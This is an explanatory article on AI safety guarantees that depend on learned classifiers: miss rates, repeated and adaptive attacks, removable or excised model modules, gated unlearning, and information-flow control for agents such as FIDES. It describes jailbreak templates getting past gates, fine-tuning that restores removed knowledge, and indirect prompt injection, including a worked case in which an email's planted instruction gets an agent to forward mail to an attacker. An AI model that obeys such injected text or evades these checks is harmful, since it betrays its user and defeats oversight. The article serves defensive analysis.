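# Safety guarantees that depend on a learned classifier

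## What does it mean for a safety guarantee to depend on a classifier?

Developers of AI systems sometimes claim that a system cannot do a certain harmful thing because of how they built it. This is a stronger claim than saying that the system usually behaves well. For example, they might claim that a chatbot cannot explain how to culture a dangerous virus because the part of the model that holds virology knowledge is off, or that an assistant cannot send money after reading a stranger's email because the software gives it no way to do so. Such a property holds *by construction*, meaning that it follows from the system's design, whatever the model inside does.

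Many of these systems also have a *gate*, a step that decides for each request whether the protection applies. The gate is often a trained model. If it decides wrongly, the protection does not take effect, however sound it is. The developer therefore has a *conditional guarantee*, meaning that the property holds if the gate decides correctly.

### Classifiers and their errors

A classifier predicts which of a set of discrete categories an input belongs to, as a spam filter does with email. This follows the definition of classification in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy and glossary from the US standards agency NIST. A *guardrail classifier* labels text going into or out of an AI system as harmful or harmless, so that the system can block or divert harmful text. A *router* is a gate that chooses which of several models or modules handles a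 request. A common arrangement is to send flagged requests to a weaker or safer *fallback model*. A *learned gate* is a gate whose decision comes from a trained model, unlike a password check.

Most classifiers produce a score, and the developer picks a threshold at which the score counts as a flag. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, a theory of safety checks on AI agents, defines the two possible errors as conditional probabilities:

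- miss rate = P(no flag | the input is harmful)
- false alarm rate = P(flag | the input is harmless)

A stricter threshold catches more would-be poisoners but also blocks more biology students. When harmful and harmless inputs get overlapping scores, no threshold eliminates both errors. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) proves an extreme version of this for classifiers that vet a system's changes to itself. If safe and unsafe changes overlap in the features available to the classifier, a classifier that never accepts an unsafe change must also reject every safe one.

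A single accuracy figure hides all this. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a classifier that passes every request is 99.99% accurate but has a miss rate of 100%. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati, 2026) states formally that a number mixing the two errors is neither an upper bound on unsafe grants nor a proxy for them.

Two kinds of attack come up often. In a *jailbreak*, a user words a request to get around the restrictions on a model's outputs. In *prompt injection*, an attacker exploits an application that pastes untrusted text into the same prompt as its own instructions. In the indirect form, the attacker is a third party. Microsoft (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to summarise a web page that contains instructions in white text on a white background, which the model follows.

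### What the guarantee rests on

Some guarantees hold for every input. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes one, a machine-checked proof about the boundary between an AI model and the outside world. The proof allows the model to take any action, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the model, its training or its prompting. It does depend on what security engineers call a *trusted computing base*, the components that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. Here they include the boundary policy, the proof checker and its compiler, a small piece of connecting code, and the assumption that every external effect passes through the boundary the proof describes. An attacker who can only write text for the model to read can't change any of these.

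Other guarantees hold if a credential or a fixed rule is right. Ray uses the example of an imaginary assistant that can send email and move money. One rule caps the total it may transfer to any recipient in a day, and another stops all sending once the user revokes access. Software can check both exactly, by adding up the day's transfers and looking up whether access has been revoked. The guarantee fails if somebody set the wrong cap, or if a thief has the user's password.

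Rules written from a policy's prose are often wrong. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati turned sentences from five public access-control policies into rules that refuse requests outright, then compared each rule with every request the policy allows. For instance, one sentence in a policy restricts invoices to the sales department, but another lets auditors read them. Of 23 rules that one author transcribed faithfully from explicit restrictions, 16 refused something the policy permits, and three language models doing the same task blind got 50% to 66% wrong. These mistakes harm legitimate users by refusing too much, but they are easy to find. The largest policies have 600,000 and 794,250 possible requests, and an old laptop ran all the checks in about a tenth of a second. A chatbot can't be checked this way because nobody can list every sentence a person might type.

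The remaining guarantees hold if a trained model judges the input correctly. Ray's assistant also has a rule of this sort, which is never to email personal information to someone outside an approved list. Checking the list is a simple lookup, but whether a message "contains personal information" depends on its meaning, which only a fallible judge can assess. In *Visual Confused Deputy*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) are unusually open about a dependence like this. Their classifier vets the mouse clicks of an AI agent that operates a computer. They call it "the sole enforcement point", identify its miss rate as the residual risk (between 0% and 12.6%, depending on the test set), and state that they did not model an attacker who tries to fool it.

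### How the condition gets lost

A model could have a removable virology module that lets it help a vaccine researcher, and have little virology to offer anyone when the module is off. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes similar small models, in which each module is set to on or off without a learned router. The paper leaves open who or what chooses the setting. A developer could use a classifier to choose it, keeping the module off unless the classifier judges the request legitimate.

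Testers now switch the module off and try to get virology out of the model. They fail, even with jailbreaks, because little of the capability is left in the model. Their finding that no prompt retrieves the capability with the module off is about as close to a guarantee for every input as this field gets. A summary of the work then claims that users without a legitimate need cannot reach the capability, by construction. That is true only if the classifier, which decides whether the module is on, labels their requests correctly, and the summary omits this condition.

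People can overstate a guarantee that depends on a classifier without being dishonest, because everything after the classifier's decision is fixed and predictable, and it is easy to describe a system by its most reliable part. Microsoft distinguishes deterministic defences, which can guarantee that a particular attack fails, from probabilistic ones, which only make an attack less likely to succeed. It counts Prompt Shields, its classifier for prompt injection, as probabilistic. When Prompt Shields flags a prompt, the application has to block it or take some other defensive action. An engineer can make the blocking deterministic, but the protection as a whole is still probabilistic because it depends on the flagging.

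Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) describe the problem in terms of the trusted computing base in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*. Processors use a marker called the no-execute bit to avoid running stored data as a program, and much of computer security depends on it working every time. They ask the reader to imagine building on a no-execute bit that is probabilistic. A developer who relies on having trained a model never to do something is in roughly this position. The paper calls such a guarantee "inherently conditional and statistical".

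A system can use a learned gate without making it part of the trusted computing base. In the architecture that Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati study, a fixed shield runs last and refuses every request on its list, so an attacker who takes over a statistical gate upstream still cannot get a listed request granted. The virology example has no such last step, so the module turns on once the classifier approves a request.

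### Two factors of risk

Take a request that is in fact harmful. Let ε be the classifier's miss rate on such requests, p the chance that harm follows once the module is wrongly on, and q the chance that harm follows with the module off. Then

P(harm | harmful request) = (1 − ε) · q + ε · p

The construction is meant to reduce q. If removal of the module were perfect, q would be zero and the first term would vanish, leaving **ε · p**. This is the chance that the gate misses, times the chance of harm if it does. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati derive the same product for their shield. There, ε is the chance that a request on the deny list appears to the shield as one that isn't, and p is the chance that the untrusted model behind the decision then grants it. The rate of unsafe grants is exactly ε · p, so it can't exceed ε, and it equals ε only if the model grants every request that the shield misses.

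Suppose ε is 0.1%, p is 50%, and 10,000 harmful requests arrive in a year. If the model without its module still does harm 1% of the time, about 100 requests end in harm. Perfect removal would prevent all of those outcomes, but it would not affect the ten requests that get past the classifier, five of which end in harm.

Neither remaining factor depends on whether the module can be removed. The miss rate, ε, depends on how the developer trained the classifier and who writes the requests. The other factor, p, depends on how good the full model is at virology, so it probably rises with every improvement that makes the module more useful to the vaccine researcher. A cautious developer would set p to 1 and assume that the protection depends entirely on ε.

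### Many tries

A miss rate of 0.1% sounds small. It describes one try, and attackers are free to try again. If each try independently gets through with probability ε, the chance that all k tries fail is (1 − ε)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − ε)^k

With ε = 0.001 and k = 1,000, this probability is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. It first exceeds 50% on the attacker's 693rd try.

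| Miss rate | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Making the classifier ten times better forces the attacker to send about ten times as many requests, which may not be much of an obstacle for someone with a script and a few spare accounts. The same problem can arise without an attacker. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, study automated planners whose proposals must pass a check. They point out that a planner that simply proposes something else after each rejection also raises the chance that an unsafe proposal gets through.

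Published results often give an *attack success rate* without making clear how many attempts it reflects. The term can mean the share of attempts that succeed or the share of targets that are eventually breached. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If those attempts were independent, each had about a 7% chance of success.

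The tries almost certainly weren't independent, and the formula that gives 63% depends heavily on that assumption. Wan and colleagues give the limits. If the tries all succeed or fail together, the chance of at least one success in a thousand tries stays at 0.1%. This happens when an attacker sends an identical request a thousand times to a classifier with no randomness. If the successes never coincide, the chances add up, to a maximum of 1, so a thousand tries would make success certain. An attacker who learns from each refusal also isn't limited to a fixed 0.1% chance per try.

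Because a classifier treats the same request the same way each time, an attacker gains nothing by repeating a failed request but can reuse a successful one. Suppose an attacker wants answers to 100 harmful questions. If each try has an independent 0.1% chance of success, getting all the answers takes about 100,000 tries on average. If the first success reveals wording that also works for the other 99 questions, it takes about 1,100. The attacker can then share the wording, and the miss rate for anyone who uses it is close to 100% until the developer notices and changes the classifier.

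### Averages and chosen inputs

A miss rate is an average over some collection of harmful inputs. Ray's definition makes this explicit by defining the probabilities relative to a distribution, which specifies how often each input occurs. Suppose a developer tests the virology classifier on a million harmful requests and it lets 1,000 of them through. The miss rate is 0.1%, which is correct for requests drawn the way the test drew them. But an attacker searches for one of those 1,000 requests, or for an untested one that also gets through, and the classifier fails on that input every time.

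An *adaptive attack* is designed against a particular defence, with knowledge of how it works. It breaks *exchangeability*, the statistical assumption that lets a test result carry over to later use. Under this assumption, the test data and the later data could be shuffled together without anyone noticing. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a monitor that correctly denies access 99% of the time and conclude that attackers can exploit the other 1% by using search and optimisation to find inputs that look benign. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the developer simonw likewise criticises products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, because 95% is "very much a failing grade" in web application security.

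Averages can mislead even without an attacker. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied language models rather than classifiers and estimated how likely each query was to produce a given dangerous behaviour. The highest probability they observed rose predictably with the number of queries. A small trial can therefore show no failures while a service handling billions of requests encounters a rare query that causes one.

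The worst-case miss rate, the highest chance of a miss on any single harmful input, would bound what an attacker can do. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026), a paper on attacks that spread a harmful request over several exchanges, defines a monitor's error rates this way so that they depend only on the monitor and hold whatever strategy the attacker uses. A classifier with no internal randomness either passes a given input or flags it, so its worst-case miss rate is 0 if it catches every harmful input and 1 if it misses even one, which makes the rate 1 for the classifier with an average miss rate of 0.1%.

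## When part of a model can be switched off, what decides that it is off?

Roland and colleagues' method, *gradient-routed auxiliary modules* (GRAM, July 2026), is the closest real counterpart to the removable virology module. It gives each sensitive subject its own part of a language model, which the developer can turn off. Other researchers aim for a similar effect by interfering with prompts on a forbidden subject, checking the user's account, or deleting part of the model before release. Only some of these designs use a trained model to decide whether the capability is off.

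### Modules with an off switch

A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer contains a block of weights called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). In GRAM, every layer has one large core MLP and several small ones beside it, one for each sensitive subject. The layer's output is

h_out = m₁·E₁(h_in) + m₂·E₂(h_in) + … + m_N·E_N(h_in)

where h_in is the layer's input, E₁ is the core MLP and the other E's are the modules. Each m is a switch with the value 0 or 1, and m₁ is always 1. Setting the virology switch to 0 multiplies the virology module's output by zero, so nothing a user types can bring it back.

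Switching off the virology module only helps if the model's knowledge of virology is in that module. GRAM trains on batches of text, each from one labelled source. On a batch of virology papers, the model's shared core and the virology module both run. The module always learns from the batch, but the core learns from it only with a set probability, which was 0.5 in the main tests. That value is a compromise, because a higher one makes the model better at virology but puts more of the virology into the core, which can't be switched off. On a batch of general text, the core always learns. With probability 0.2, one randomly chosen module also runs and learns, so that the core works well whether or not a module is on. All other modules neither run nor change.

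Roland and colleagues score the results by *compute ratio*, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to reach the same prediction error as the model being scored. On virology text, for example, a ratio of 0.6 means that the model predicts as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training, and a ratio of 1 means that it predicts as well as the ordinary model did after training on everything. A model that has never seen a virology paper still scores well above zero, because much of predicting virology text is predicting ordinary English.

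The main tests used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens (word pieces) of web text, code and research papers, plus about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. GRAM was compared with data filtering, which trains a separate model for each combination of subjects and leaves out the unwanted texts. After a single training run, GRAM's results were close to those of five separately trained filtered models on general text, the kept subjects and the removed subjects.

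The researchers then tried to restore the removed subjects by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further. They used 512 passages from each subject, about half a million tokens. This largely undid the effect of a rival method, which edits a finished model to make it forget. GRAM held up about as well as data filtering. The paper describes this as a limited attack and expects that much more data would partly restore the knowledge even in a filtered model.

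Turning a module off removed a larger share of what an ordinary model would have learned about the subject as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and it did little harm on other subjects. This is probably because small models mostly learn general language, which the core supplies anyway, while larger ones learn more that is specific to virology. However, there was only one training run at each of the two largest sizes, and 5 billion parameters is still small. It is also unknown whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. All the scores measure prediction error, so nobody has tested whether a model with its module off could help someone culture a virus.

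GRAM has no learned router, so something outside the model has to set the switches. Roland and colleagues suggest turning modules on only in authorised deployments. They also found that gradually raising a module's weight from 0 to 1 restores full capability in its subject without affecting general performance. The guarantee therefore depends on what controls that weight.

### The labels behind the modules

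GRAM also depends on labels that mark which training texts are virology. In the main tests, the researchers based these labels on where each text was stored, such as a biomedical archive or a preprint server's subject category. They assumed that every text had an accurate label, except in one experiment where they labelled only half of the training data.

Filtering has no good way to handle unlabelled texts, so it treated them as general and trained on them. When GRAM trains on an unlabelled batch, all its modules run and the whole model is updated. The average compute ratio on the removed subjects, where lower means better removal, was 0.85 for filtering and 0.60 for GRAM. GRAM therefore did better than filtering, which is the gold standard when labels are complete. The proposed explanation is absorption. Once labelled papers have made a module good at virology, unlabelled virology papers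 mostly change that module too, so switching it off also removes their content. The researchers have not yet confirmed this directly.

Missing labels are a milder problem than wrong ones. If someone labels a virology paper as general text, GRAM's training rule always puts what the model learns from it into the shared weights. A company training on much of the web couldn't label it by hand and would probably use a classifier. The classifier's misses could then weaken the guarantee even if a password controls the switch.

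Unlike misses by a gate that reads requests, these labelling errors raise q, the chance of harm with the module off, and leave the gate's miss rate ε unchanged. A labelling error would be easier for a developer to tolerate, because it doesn't change after training ends. The developer can turn the module off and measure how much virology is left, and an attacker can't get a different label by rewording a request.

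### Recognising the subject at answer time

GRAM requires training a new model from scratch. *Machine unlearning* aims to make a finished model behave as if it had never seen certain texts. Most unlearning methods change the model's weights, which often damages its other abilities. Another approach takes less compute. It leaves the weights alone and intervenes only when a prompt is about the forbidden subject, so it needs a way to recognise those prompts.

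An early version of this came from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*. They trained a small language model as a classifier, which estimates the probability p_C that a prompt x is about something the main model should forget. With a threshold τ, the rule is

- if p_C(x) ≥ τ, the main model receives a corrupted version of x
- otherwise, it receives x unchanged

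A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. The method corrupts these embeddings by changing the first number in each one by an amount tuned in advance. This cut DeepSeek-V2-Chat's biology score on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, from 76.5% to 23.2%, about what it would get by guessing among four options. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed at 74.7%.

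These scores imply a low miss rate on the test questions. If the classifier had let through one biology question in ten, the score would have been about 30%. The questions were also new to the classifier, which had trained on synthetic ones. For TOFU, by contrast, an unlearning benchmark of questions about invented authors, the classifier trained on all the questions to be forgotten, so its success there is weak evidence that it would catch the same questions worded differently. Liu and colleagues did not design the classifiers to resist jailbreaks, but they report that the classifiers help against them and that more varied training data helps further. A prompt that gets past the classifier reaches the original model, which still has all of its biology knowledge.

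In *GUARD*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2025) add more steps after the classifier. When a small neural network flags a prompt, the system looks up the most similar answer among those to be forgotten, and a language model picks out the phrases that reveal that answer. As the main model writes its reply, the system discards any continuation that contains one of these phrases or a word too close to one in meaning. Deng, Liu and colleagues conclude that this "ensures that sensitive content marked for unlearning is never produced during generation".

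This sentence holds only if the classifier flags the prompt, the lookup finds the right answer, and the list of phrases is complete. Each of these depends on a trained model. If the classifier misses the prompt, there is no list of forbidden phrases and the model answers as usual. Such misses seem to be rare on ordinary TOFU questions. The overlap between a Llama 2 model's replies and the true answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.99 to 0.39, compared with 0.41 for a model that had never seen the answers.

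Benchmark scores like these mix the gate's errors with the effect of whatever happens after it. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, report how often the gate itself fires. (Their method is separate from GUARD, although its short name is GUARD-IT.) Before deployment, it sorts the texts to be forgotten into clusters by topic and records the average internal activity that each cluster causes in the model. When a prompt arrives, a small text encoder turns it into a vector and compares it with the centre of each cluster. The gate fires if the cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way, is at least 0.55 for any cluster. The method then turns the model's internal state h away from the forgotten topic:

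h′ = (h − αv) · ‖h‖ / ‖h − αv‖

Here v is a direction associated with the topic, and α sets the strength, usually 0.2 or 0.3. The fraction restores the original length of h, which helps keep the reply fluent. If no cluster is similar enough, the unmodified model generates the reply.

The method can't do without a gate. When the researchers removed the gate and the clusters and steered on every prompt, the smallest model's score on everything it was supposed to remember fell to zero. With the gate in place, they measured how often it fired on three kinds of prompt:

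| Prompts | Gate fires | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain questions about the forgotten authors | 86% | 14% missed |
| The same questions inside jailbreak templates | 74% | 26% missed |
| Unrelated questions | 1% | 1% false alarms |

The gate missed about 28 of the 200 forgotten questions in their original wording, even though the clusters came from the same set of authors as the questions. The jailbreak templates didn't change the questions and only added text around them, such as a claim of authority. The 26% is an average over seven templates, none of them designed with this gate in mind. An attacker would use whichever template worked best, or write a new one.

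Turani and colleagues conclude that the gate still works under these attacks, because the average overlap with the true answers was 0.37 with the gate on and 0.63 with it off. That is a real improvement on average, but on about a quarter of the wrapped questions, the person asking gets the model with no unlearning.

Steering can fail even when the gate fires. In one published example, the 8-billion-parameter model still correctly gave the occupations of a fictional author's parents, which the researchers attributed to steering that was too weak for a model of that size. Both terms of the risk formula are therefore clearly above zero for this method.

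### An invariance that comes from training

An appendix to the same paper calls the gate "paraphrase-invariant by construction", on the grounds that the encoder is trained to map paraphrases to nearby points. If that were enough, rewording a question could never get it past the gate.

The guarantee that holds by construction is much weaker. Two prompts with exactly the same vector get the same decision, and we can calculate how far a vector can move before the decision could change. Suppose a question has a cosine similarity of 0.70 to the nearest cluster, which is an angle of about 45.6 degrees. The threshold of 0.55 corresponds to about 56.6 degrees, so any rewording whose vector is within 11 degrees of the original must also set off the gate. That requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 between the two wordings, and many ordinary paraphrases won't be that similar. They may well still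 set off the gate, but the geometry doesn't guarantee it. A question that only just reaches the threshold has no margin.

Whether the encoder places a paraphrase close enough depends on what it learned. It is a general-purpose model with 22 million parameters, trained for semantic search. Training rewarded it for placing similar texts near each other on average across its training data. This is a good reason to expect the gate to handle most rewordings, and it is the same kind of reason one would give for trusting any other classifier.

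The researchers did test paraphrases of the roughly 40 questions in the smallest TOFU split, and found that the curves for forgetting, usefulness and fluency were identical to those for the original wording. They didn't report how often the gate fired on the paraphrases, so there is no miss rate to compare with the 14% and the 26%.

Another experiment by Turani and colleagues suggests that this test was fairly easy. They replaced the encoder with BM25, a decades-old formula that scores texts by the words they share, and the gate worked just as well. A paraphrased question about an invented author will usually still contain the author's name, so even word matching can catch it, but dangerous biology has no single name that every request must include. They expect that word matching would not be enough where the forbidden and permitted topics overlap more.

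### A switch that reads the account

A gate can use account data to decide which parts of a model can run, without interpreting the prompt. Huang and Singh (2026) do this in *Policy-Masked Private Experts* with *mixture-of-experts* models. Each layer of such a model has many small blocks, or experts, and a learned router scores the experts for every token and runs only the few with the highest scores. Huang and Singh add a pool of private experts to two layers of a finished model and train only the private experts.

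Before the router chooses, the system adds a mask to each expert's score:

- 0, if the user is authorised and the expert is private
- 0, if the user is not authorised and the expert is public
- −∞, in all other cases

An expert with a score of −∞ can never be among the highest, whatever the router has learned. The system still uses a learned router, but it can select only from the permitted experts. This matters because attackers can manipulate routers, a risk that Huang and Singh cite as a reason not to rely on one for security.

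The authorisation is a true-or-false value that the operator's software supplies separately from the prompt, so a user can't change it by claiming to be an administrator. The system refuses access if the value is missing or malformed, for example if it is the text "true" instead of the logical value.

The paper separates three claims. The first is that no private expert runs for an unauthorised user, which follows from the mask, provided that the surrounding software works. The second is that training changed only the private experts, which the researchers checked by comparing fingerprints of all the other weights before and after. The third is that the private experts make the model better at something. This is an empirical question, and the answer depended on the test. The private experts, which were trained to use software tools, raised a Qwen model's score from 50.7% to 72.0% on one outside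 benchmark. On another, which the researchers kept sealed until the end, the score fell from 15.0% to 14.4%.

To test the mask, they wrote 64 scenarios with 152 access decisions. Some scenarios had users impersonating administrators, and others mixed authorised and unauthorised requests in one batch or involved attempts to reuse stored data from an authorised session. Refusal was correct for 96 of those decisions, and no private expert ran in any of them. Separate counters attached to the experts matched the system's own log.

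For a learned gate, 96 correct refusals out of 96 would be fairly weak evidence, since a gate with a miss rate of 3% would get all 96 right about one time in 20. Here the formula already excludes the private experts, and the tests checked for bugs in the code that applies it.

Such bugs are a real possibility. For comparison, the researchers trained an adapter, a set of small additions to the existing experts with about the same number of weights in total, and put it behind a similar access check. Although no classifier was involved, the counters still recorded 1,225 calls to parts of the adapter when access was refused. This was only 0.04% as many as the 2,887,794 calls recorded with access allowed, and the problem was not obvious from the model's scores. The result comes from one implementation, which the researchers examined only after their main experiments.

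The larger limitation is that the model may be able to do a task even when no private expert runs, because nothing has removed the skill from its public part. Huang and Singh say that a refusal "must never be marketed as proof" that a user cannot get at the capability. Their design would restrict access to dangerous virology only if the public weights had little virology to begin with. GRAM is an attempt to meet that condition when its modules are off, but it leaves control of the switches to the provider, who might reasonably use an account check like this one.

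### Cutting the experts out

If a developer deletes the dangerous part of a model before release, that part no longer needs to be switched off. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) do this in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* with a method called REX, which they apply to mixture-of-experts models that have already learned hazardous material.

The developer first finds the experts that the model uses more for hazardous text than for general text, and copies eight of them in each layer. In further training, hazardous text changes only the copies, and general text changes only the original experts, with the copies masked out as above. The copies gradually hold more of the hazardous knowledge, and the originals lose some of theirs. The developer then deletes the copies.

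A Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters initially scored 83.2% on WMDP biology. Deleting the copies lowered the score to 62.9%, still far above the 25% expected from guessing, because the rest of the hazardous knowledge was in the original experts and other shared weights. A cleanup step, which uses a conventional unlearning method on the remaining weights, lowered the score to 32.4%. So more than half of the reduction came from the kind of weight editing that REX is meant to improve on.

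But putting the copies back into the cleaned model raised the score to 80.8%, so they do matter. In another model, deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts barely changed the score.

People who download a model often fine-tune it, and this can restore what unlearning removed. Jin and colleagues trained their models on another 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, without the life-science material. The REX model's biology score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, while the best competing method's score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%.

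This comparison is less favourable to a public release than it looks. To get 42.8%, the researchers restored the copies before the extra training, so that the copies would absorb any hazardous knowledge the training brought back, and then deleted them, which only someone who has the copies can do. When they trained the cut-down model directly, as a member of the public would have to, its score rose to 63.0%. That is still better than conventional unlearning, but it is a large recovery from data that wasn't about biology. Someone who wanted the knowledge back would presumably choose more relevant data.

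### What each arrangement costs

| Design | What sets the switch | What must still work | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | Whatever the provider chooses | Training labels, and the control over the switches | Pretraining a model in a new way |
| Unlearning at answer time | A trained model that reads the prompt | That model's judgement of every prompt | The knowledge stays in the weights |
| Private experts | Account data | The login system, the mask and the separation of stored data | Vetting users |
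| Excised experts | Nothing, once the part is gone | Training labels, the cleanup and resistance to fine-tuning | Loss of legitimate knowledge |

Unlearning at answer time takes by far the least computation. Turani and colleagues needed between one and eleven minutes on a single graphics processor to prepare their method, and a new request to forget something requires only another run. But the operator has to keep the weights private, because anyone who has them can remove the gate and recover the original model. The operator also has to protect the stored clusters, which derive from the material to be forgotten.

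Account checks are more reliable, but they only identify who is asking, not what that person wants the answer for. An authorised scientist can misuse the virology module or pass its answers on to someone else. Huang and Singh list several other things that could defeat their guarantee, including a compromised policy service or a fault in the code that keeps users' stored data apart, and they did not study whether timing or memory use could leak information. Account checks may also exclude people who have good reasons but no credentials, such as a student or a researcher at a small laboratory unknown to the provider.

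Classifiers probably remain attractive because they don't require the provider to know who is asking. With one, a model can answer a stranger's harmless question about viruses and refuse a dangerous one. A provider could also vet users, and switch on that part of the model only when a vetted user makes a request that the classifier labels harmless. The classifier would be no less likely to miss a given dangerous request, but fewer people could try to exploit its mistakes, and the provider could close the account of anyone who kept trying.

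Deleting knowledge from a model avoids having to decide who may use it, but everyone who uses the public model is affected. In the REX experiments, ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the questions on MMLU but accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop in the score after hazardous biology was removed. Vaccine researchers lose this knowledge along with attackers. A developer who finds a mistake after releasing the weights also can't take them back.

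Jin and colleagues keep the full model for authorised users, so the provider has two models and must decide which one answers each request. If it uses a classifier to decide, it has built a router with a fallback model, and any harmful request the classifier misses goes to the full model, which still has all its experts.

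## Where do classifiers enter security designs for AI agents?

A router or a removable module responds to the user's request. An AI agent, a language model that can call tools such as a mailbox or a payment system, also processes text from strangers. A prompt injection in that text can make the agent work against its user, so the system needs a way to determine which text the agent may act on.

A classifier can protect an AI agent by looking for planted instructions. *Information-flow control*, which dates from the 1970s, instead tracks where data came from and ignores its content. Its strict form uses no learned classifier, but it blocks a good deal of ordinary work. Some recent designs allow part of that work by letting a trained model relax the rules.

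### Labels and a fixed check

In information-flow control, every piece of data carries labels. An integrity label marks it as trusted (T) or untrusted (U). A confidentiality label marks it as public or secret, or lists the people who may read it. New data takes the most restrictive combination of the labels of whatever went into it:

- trusted + untrusted = untrusted
- public + secret = secret
- readers {Ana, Ben, Carla} + readers {Ben, Carla, Dev} = readers {Ben, Carla}

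Before the agent acts, an ordinary program compares the labels with a fixed policy, such as "only trusted data may influence a payment". The program never interprets the text, so an attacker can't get past it by choosing different words.

Language models make it difficult to track which inputs affect a result. In ordinary software, an analyst can often work this out, but any word in a model's prompt might affect any word of its output. The safe assumption is that the output depends on the whole prompt. One email from a stranger then makes the whole conversation untrusted, along with everything the model does afterwards. Much of this spread is unnecessary, and researchers call the unnecessary part *label creep*.

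### FIDES step by step

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present a Microsoft design called FIDES that keeps untrusted text away from the model making the decisions. That model is the *planner*, which chooses the tools to call. An ordinary program around it handles the labels:

1. The user's request and the developer's instructions start out as trusted and public.
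2. When a tool returns data, each field gets its own labels. The body of an email might be untrusted, for instance, while its timestamp is trusted.
3. If a field's label is more restrictive than the conversation's, FIDES stores the field in a hidden variable and gives the planner only the variable's name.
4. The planner can pass the variable to a tool without reading it. It can also send it to a *quarantined model*, a second language model with no tools, whose answer goes into another hidden variable and keeps the labels of everything that went into it. If the planner opens a variable itself, the conversation takes on that variable's labels.
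5. Before each tool call, the program checks the policy. To send a message, for example, the decision to send it and the choice of recipient must both be trusted, but the text of the message can be untrusted.

The quarantined model can still follow a planted instruction and write an empty or false summary. But it can't call a tool, and the planner never reads the summary, so the attacker can't use the summary to choose the next action.

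Some tasks require the planner to learn something from the hidden text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, and a policy can let the planner act on that answer. *Kaer* (2026), a design for systems of several agents, classes this as *endorsement*, which means raising the integrity of untrusted data by passing it through a trusted channel. The quarantined model acts as a classifier, but the limit on the attacker doesn't depend on its accuracy. An attacker who controls the answer can cause a bogus meeting but can't fit a new instruction into a yes or no.

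Costa and colleagues also prove a confidentiality property called explicit secrecy, which rules out direct flows of secret data to places an outsider can observe. It doesn't cover what an outsider could infer from the order of the agent's tool calls.

FIDES was tested with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, and 36 tasks that an attacker tries to get the agent to do. The completion rates below are for runs without an attack, averaged over the four environments.

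| Agent | Successful injections, checks off | Successful injections, checks on | Tasks completed, checks off | Tasks completed, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner | 152 | 0 | 84% | 42% |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 | 61% | 50% |

The injection counts reflect the researchers' manual review of the successful attacks. AgentDojo's scorer counted three successes against FIDES with checks on, but the researchers judged that none were real. Hiding text from the planner prevented most attacks, and the policy check stopped the rest. Without the check, the planner could open an untrusted variable and carry on as before. FIDES outperformed the ordinary planner with checks on by about 8 percentage points, and by 16 with o1, a stronger reasoning model.

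The zeros depend on how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels were right for every attack in the test. This is a reasonable way to test the checks, but it doesn't measure how often labels would be wrong in a real deployment.

### Letting a classifier upgrade the label

Costa and colleagues mention in their discussion that a system might upgrade a document from untrusted to trusted after running it through an off-the-shelf prompt-injection classifier, though no classifier assigned labels in their tests. They warn against weakening the guarantees too much by relying on "probabilistic detectors and LLM decisions".

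Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions, for instance to schedule a payment. FIDES deliberately blocks most of these tasks because the file is untrusted. Developers therefore have a reason to want a classifier that can upgrade the file to trusted, so that the agent can proceed.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One email contains a planted instruction to forward the newest message in the mailbox to an outside address. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on FIDES, with a policy for sending data out that suits this case. The agent can send a message if the decision to send it is trusted, or if every recipient is already allowed to read its contents.

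| Step | No upgrade | Upgrade after the classifier misses the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fetches the email | The body is untrusted | The body is untrusted, then becomes trusted |
| FIDES compares it with the conversation, which is trusted | The body is more restrictive, so it goes into a hidden variable | The labels match, so the planner gets the full text |
| A model writes the summary | The quarantined model writes it, and it is untrusted | The planner writes it, and it is trusted |
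| The planner proposes its next actions | Send the summary to the manager | Send the summary to the manager, and forward the newest message to the attacker |
| The program labels those decisions | Trusted | Trusted |
| The program checks the policy | It allows the message | It allows both messages |

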